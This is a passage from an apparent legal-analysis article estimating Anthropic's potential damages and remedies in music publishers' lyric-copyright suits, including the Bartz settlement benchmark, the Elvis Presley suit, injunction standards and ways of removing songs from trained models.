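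A jury may award far more than the minimum even when the list of songs is long. The jury in the Cox case awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 each. The plaintiffs never collected the money, because an appeals court threw out the damages in 2024. The Supreme Court later ruled for Cox.

To win more than $30,000 a song, Sony and Warner would have to prove that Anthropic knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Their evidence for this is much stronger on the pirated books, which staff described as illegal at the time, than on training. Judge Alsup later held that training was fair use, so it would be hard to call Anthropic reckless for believing the same.

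The timing of registration could shorten the list of songs too. An owner generally can't get statutory damages for infringement that began before it registered the work, unless it registered within a short grace period after publication. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say they have registered every song on both lists. Old hits should have been registered early enough, but Anthropic will want to check the dates for newer songs.

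### What each defense would take off the bill

Each defense would remove only part of what Anthropic could owe, because the company would still have to pay for a song if the publishers can prove any other infringement of it.

| If Anthropic wins on | It no longer owes | It could still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use for training | Awards based on training copies | Awards for songs in pirated books or Claude's answers |
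| Users make the copies in Claude's answers | Awards based on output | Awards based on training or torrenting |
| The three-year deadline for the downloads | Awards based on torrenting | Awards based on training or output |
| CMI | Up to $25,000 per violation | All the copyright awards |
| Willfulness | Anything above $30,000 per song | Up to $30,000 per song |

Most of the potential damages depend on the training claim. If Anthropic wins on training and CMI but loses on 500 torrented songs and the six songs that Claude allegedly returned to outside users, it would owe between $379,500 and $75.9 million, assuming no song is in both groups. The top of that range is about 4 percent of the $1.75 billion ceiling for 10,000 songs.

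The publishers could choose actual damages and Anthropic's profits instead, but they would need to connect Anthropic's revenue to their lyrics, which is difficult when most subscribers use Claude for other things. The publishers also want attorneys' fees and interest, which a court could add to either kind of award.

### What the book authors received

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is the best guide to what Anthropic might realistically pay. It works out to about $3,109 for each of the 482,460 listed books. The total was roughly 2 percent of Anthropic's maximum theoretical liability, which was about $72 billion at $150,000 a book.

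The owners' share per book barely changed after lawyers' fees because about a tenth of the books went unclaimed. Writer Beware quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's estimate of $3,127 for each claimed book. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, and would cover about 70 percent of each award.

At the *Bartz* price, 10,000 songs would cost Anthropic about $31 million. Sony and Warner could reasonably ask for more per song, because the book authors gave up only claims about past inputs, such as pirating and copying their books. The authors kept their claims over Claude's past answers and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. A music settlement that also covered Claude's answers and future models would be worth more to Anthropic.

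But the authors settled a piracy claim that Alsup thought was strong. Sony and Warner have matched only hundreds of songs to pirated books. For the rest, they rely mostly on training, where Anthropic has a much better defense, so $3,109 could be too much for those songs.

Anthropic was also under unusual pressure in 2025. Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025) quoted the law professor Ed Lee, who saw "at least the potential for business-ending liability". The publishers now cite press reports that value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and $1.75 billion is less than 0.1% of that. They use the valuation to argue that the *Bartz* settlement was too small to deter Anthropic, and would no doubt tell a jury the same.

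### The Elvis Presley suit

On October 23, 2026, owners of rights in 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded sued Anthropic. One of the owners is a subsidiary of Authentic Brands Group, which controls Presley's intellectual property. According to PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026), the owners' lawyer is Richard Busch, who also represents Round Hill and Reservoir. Anthropic told NBC News that it disagreed with the claims and would defend the case.

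News reports give different figures for the demand, depending on which claims they include. *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* (Kreps, 2026) reports $41 million, which matches the copyright claim alone ($41.1 million at $150,000 a song). Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports nearly $50 million, which matches the $47.95 million total after adding $25,000 a song for missing credits.

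Unlike Sony and Warner, the Presley owners also accuse Anthropic of circumventing technological protections. Damages for that claim can reach $2,500 per act, so one act per song would add no more than $685,000.

*Elvis Presley's songs put Claude's training under legal scrutiny* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the list of 274 songs shows which copyrights the owners are asserting, not that Anthropic trained on each one. Sony and Warner also have to show that Anthropic trained on the songs they list, and their list is many times longer.

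### Orders to stop using the lyrics

Sony and Warner are asking for a permanent injunction, a court order that would forbid Anthropic to infringe their songs in future. Winning the case doesn't entitle them to one automatically. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, the winner has had to show four things:

1. It has suffered harm that the court can't undo (irreparable harm).
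2. Money and other ordinary remedies aren't enough.
3. The order would be fair, given the hardship it would cause each side.
4. The order wouldn't damage the public interest.

To get a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is still going on, a plaintiff must meet a similar test and also show that it is likely to win. Judge Lee refused the Universal group's request for one in March 2025, partly because it was too broad. The order would have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones the group might acquire later, and Loeb & Loeb report that she saw no clear way for Anthropic to work out which songs it covered.

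She also found no irreparable harm. The group's evidence of harm to its reputation mostly concerned Claude's answers, which the guardrails agreement already covered, and she thought damages could compensate for any harm to the market, as TorrentFreak reported. She therefore did not address whether the group was likely to win.

Sony and Warner would face some of the same objections. They want an order that protects their whole catalogs, not only the songs in the two exhibits. Their licenses show that AI companies pay for lyrics, which may help them on fair use, but this also suggests that money can repair the harm, which could weaken their case for an order.

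A narrower order looks more achievable. Judge Lee could bar Anthropic from letting Claude return the lyrics of listed songs, which would mostly require the company to keep and improve its filters. An order against training on those songs would be more burdensome, though much clearer than one covering a whole catalog.

### Opening the records and destroying copies

The publishers also want an account of Anthropic's training data and methods, including which of their lyrics it used and who supplied them. Anthropic would probably object that this would reveal trade secrets. Lawyers can already get much of this information during the exchange of evidence, usually under confidentiality rules, so the request matters most if the publishers want to monitor Anthropic after the case ends.

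The publishers also ask the court to supervise the destruction of all infringing copies and to require a sworn report from Anthropic. The judge has discretion over this remedy. Deleting the songbook files would be fairly simple once nobody needs them as evidence, and Anthropic agreed in *Bartz* to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries.

It is much less clear whether Claude itself counts as an infringing copy. If a model can reproduce a whole song word for word, the publishers can argue that it contains the song in some form. But a trained model is a huge collection of numbers, and Popular AI is right that it can't be treated like a text file full of lyrics. Destroying a model for memorizing some songs would also destroy its other abilities, and most judges would look for a less drastic remedy.

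### Removing songs from a trained model

The publishers say Anthropic could "immediately" stop infringing and remove their lyrics from its training data. Removing the lyrics is realistic, though tedious. Engineers could search the data for lines from each listed song and delete the matches. They would miss some misspelled or translated copies, and would have to decide how to handle reviews that quote a chorus. Cleaning the data would affect only models trained afterward.

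Changing an existing model is harder because its ability to predict the lyrics of "Uptown Funk" is spread across many numbers that also help it write ordinary English. Anthropic would have three main options.

- **Retraining.** Engineers train a new model from the beginning on data without the lyrics. This is the most reliable method and by far the most expensive.
- **Unlearning.** They train the existing model further to make it less likely to produce the lyrics. This costs much less, but it can damage other abilities, and researchers have found that a little more training can bring back text a model had supposedly forgotten.
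- **Filtering.** They leave the model alone and block lyrics in its answers. This is quick, but the model still has whatever it memorized.

A court could combine remedies, for instance by ordering filters on current models and training data with the lyrics removed for new ones. Anthropic replaces its models often, so older versions trained on the lyrics would gradually drop out of use. The publishers would have to accept that this takes time and that nobody can test every possible way of asking for a song.

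### Licensing and settlement

News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no settlement between Anthropic and a music publisher apart from the 2024 guardrails agreement. It also reports no talks about a settlement or a license, which is consistent with Sony and Warner's allegation that Anthropic never asked them for a license.

The publishers don't name their AI licensees in the complaint. One is probably Klay, which announced deals in November 2025 with the publishing arms of all three major music groups.

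Anthropic has some reason to wait before settling. If Judge Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, the price of a settlement will fall sharply. Paying Sony and Warner now would also give the plaintiffs in the six other music suits a figure to bargain from. The publishers also have reason to wait, because a ruling against Anthropic would raise the price.

A deal could still include a license covering both past and future use of the songs, which would give the publishers a regular income. Damages awarded in a verdict would pay for past infringement but wouldn't give Anthropic permission to use the songs in its next model. Anthropic would probably want the license to cover Claude's answers as well as its training, so that users could look up or translate a lyric without a filter blocking the answer.
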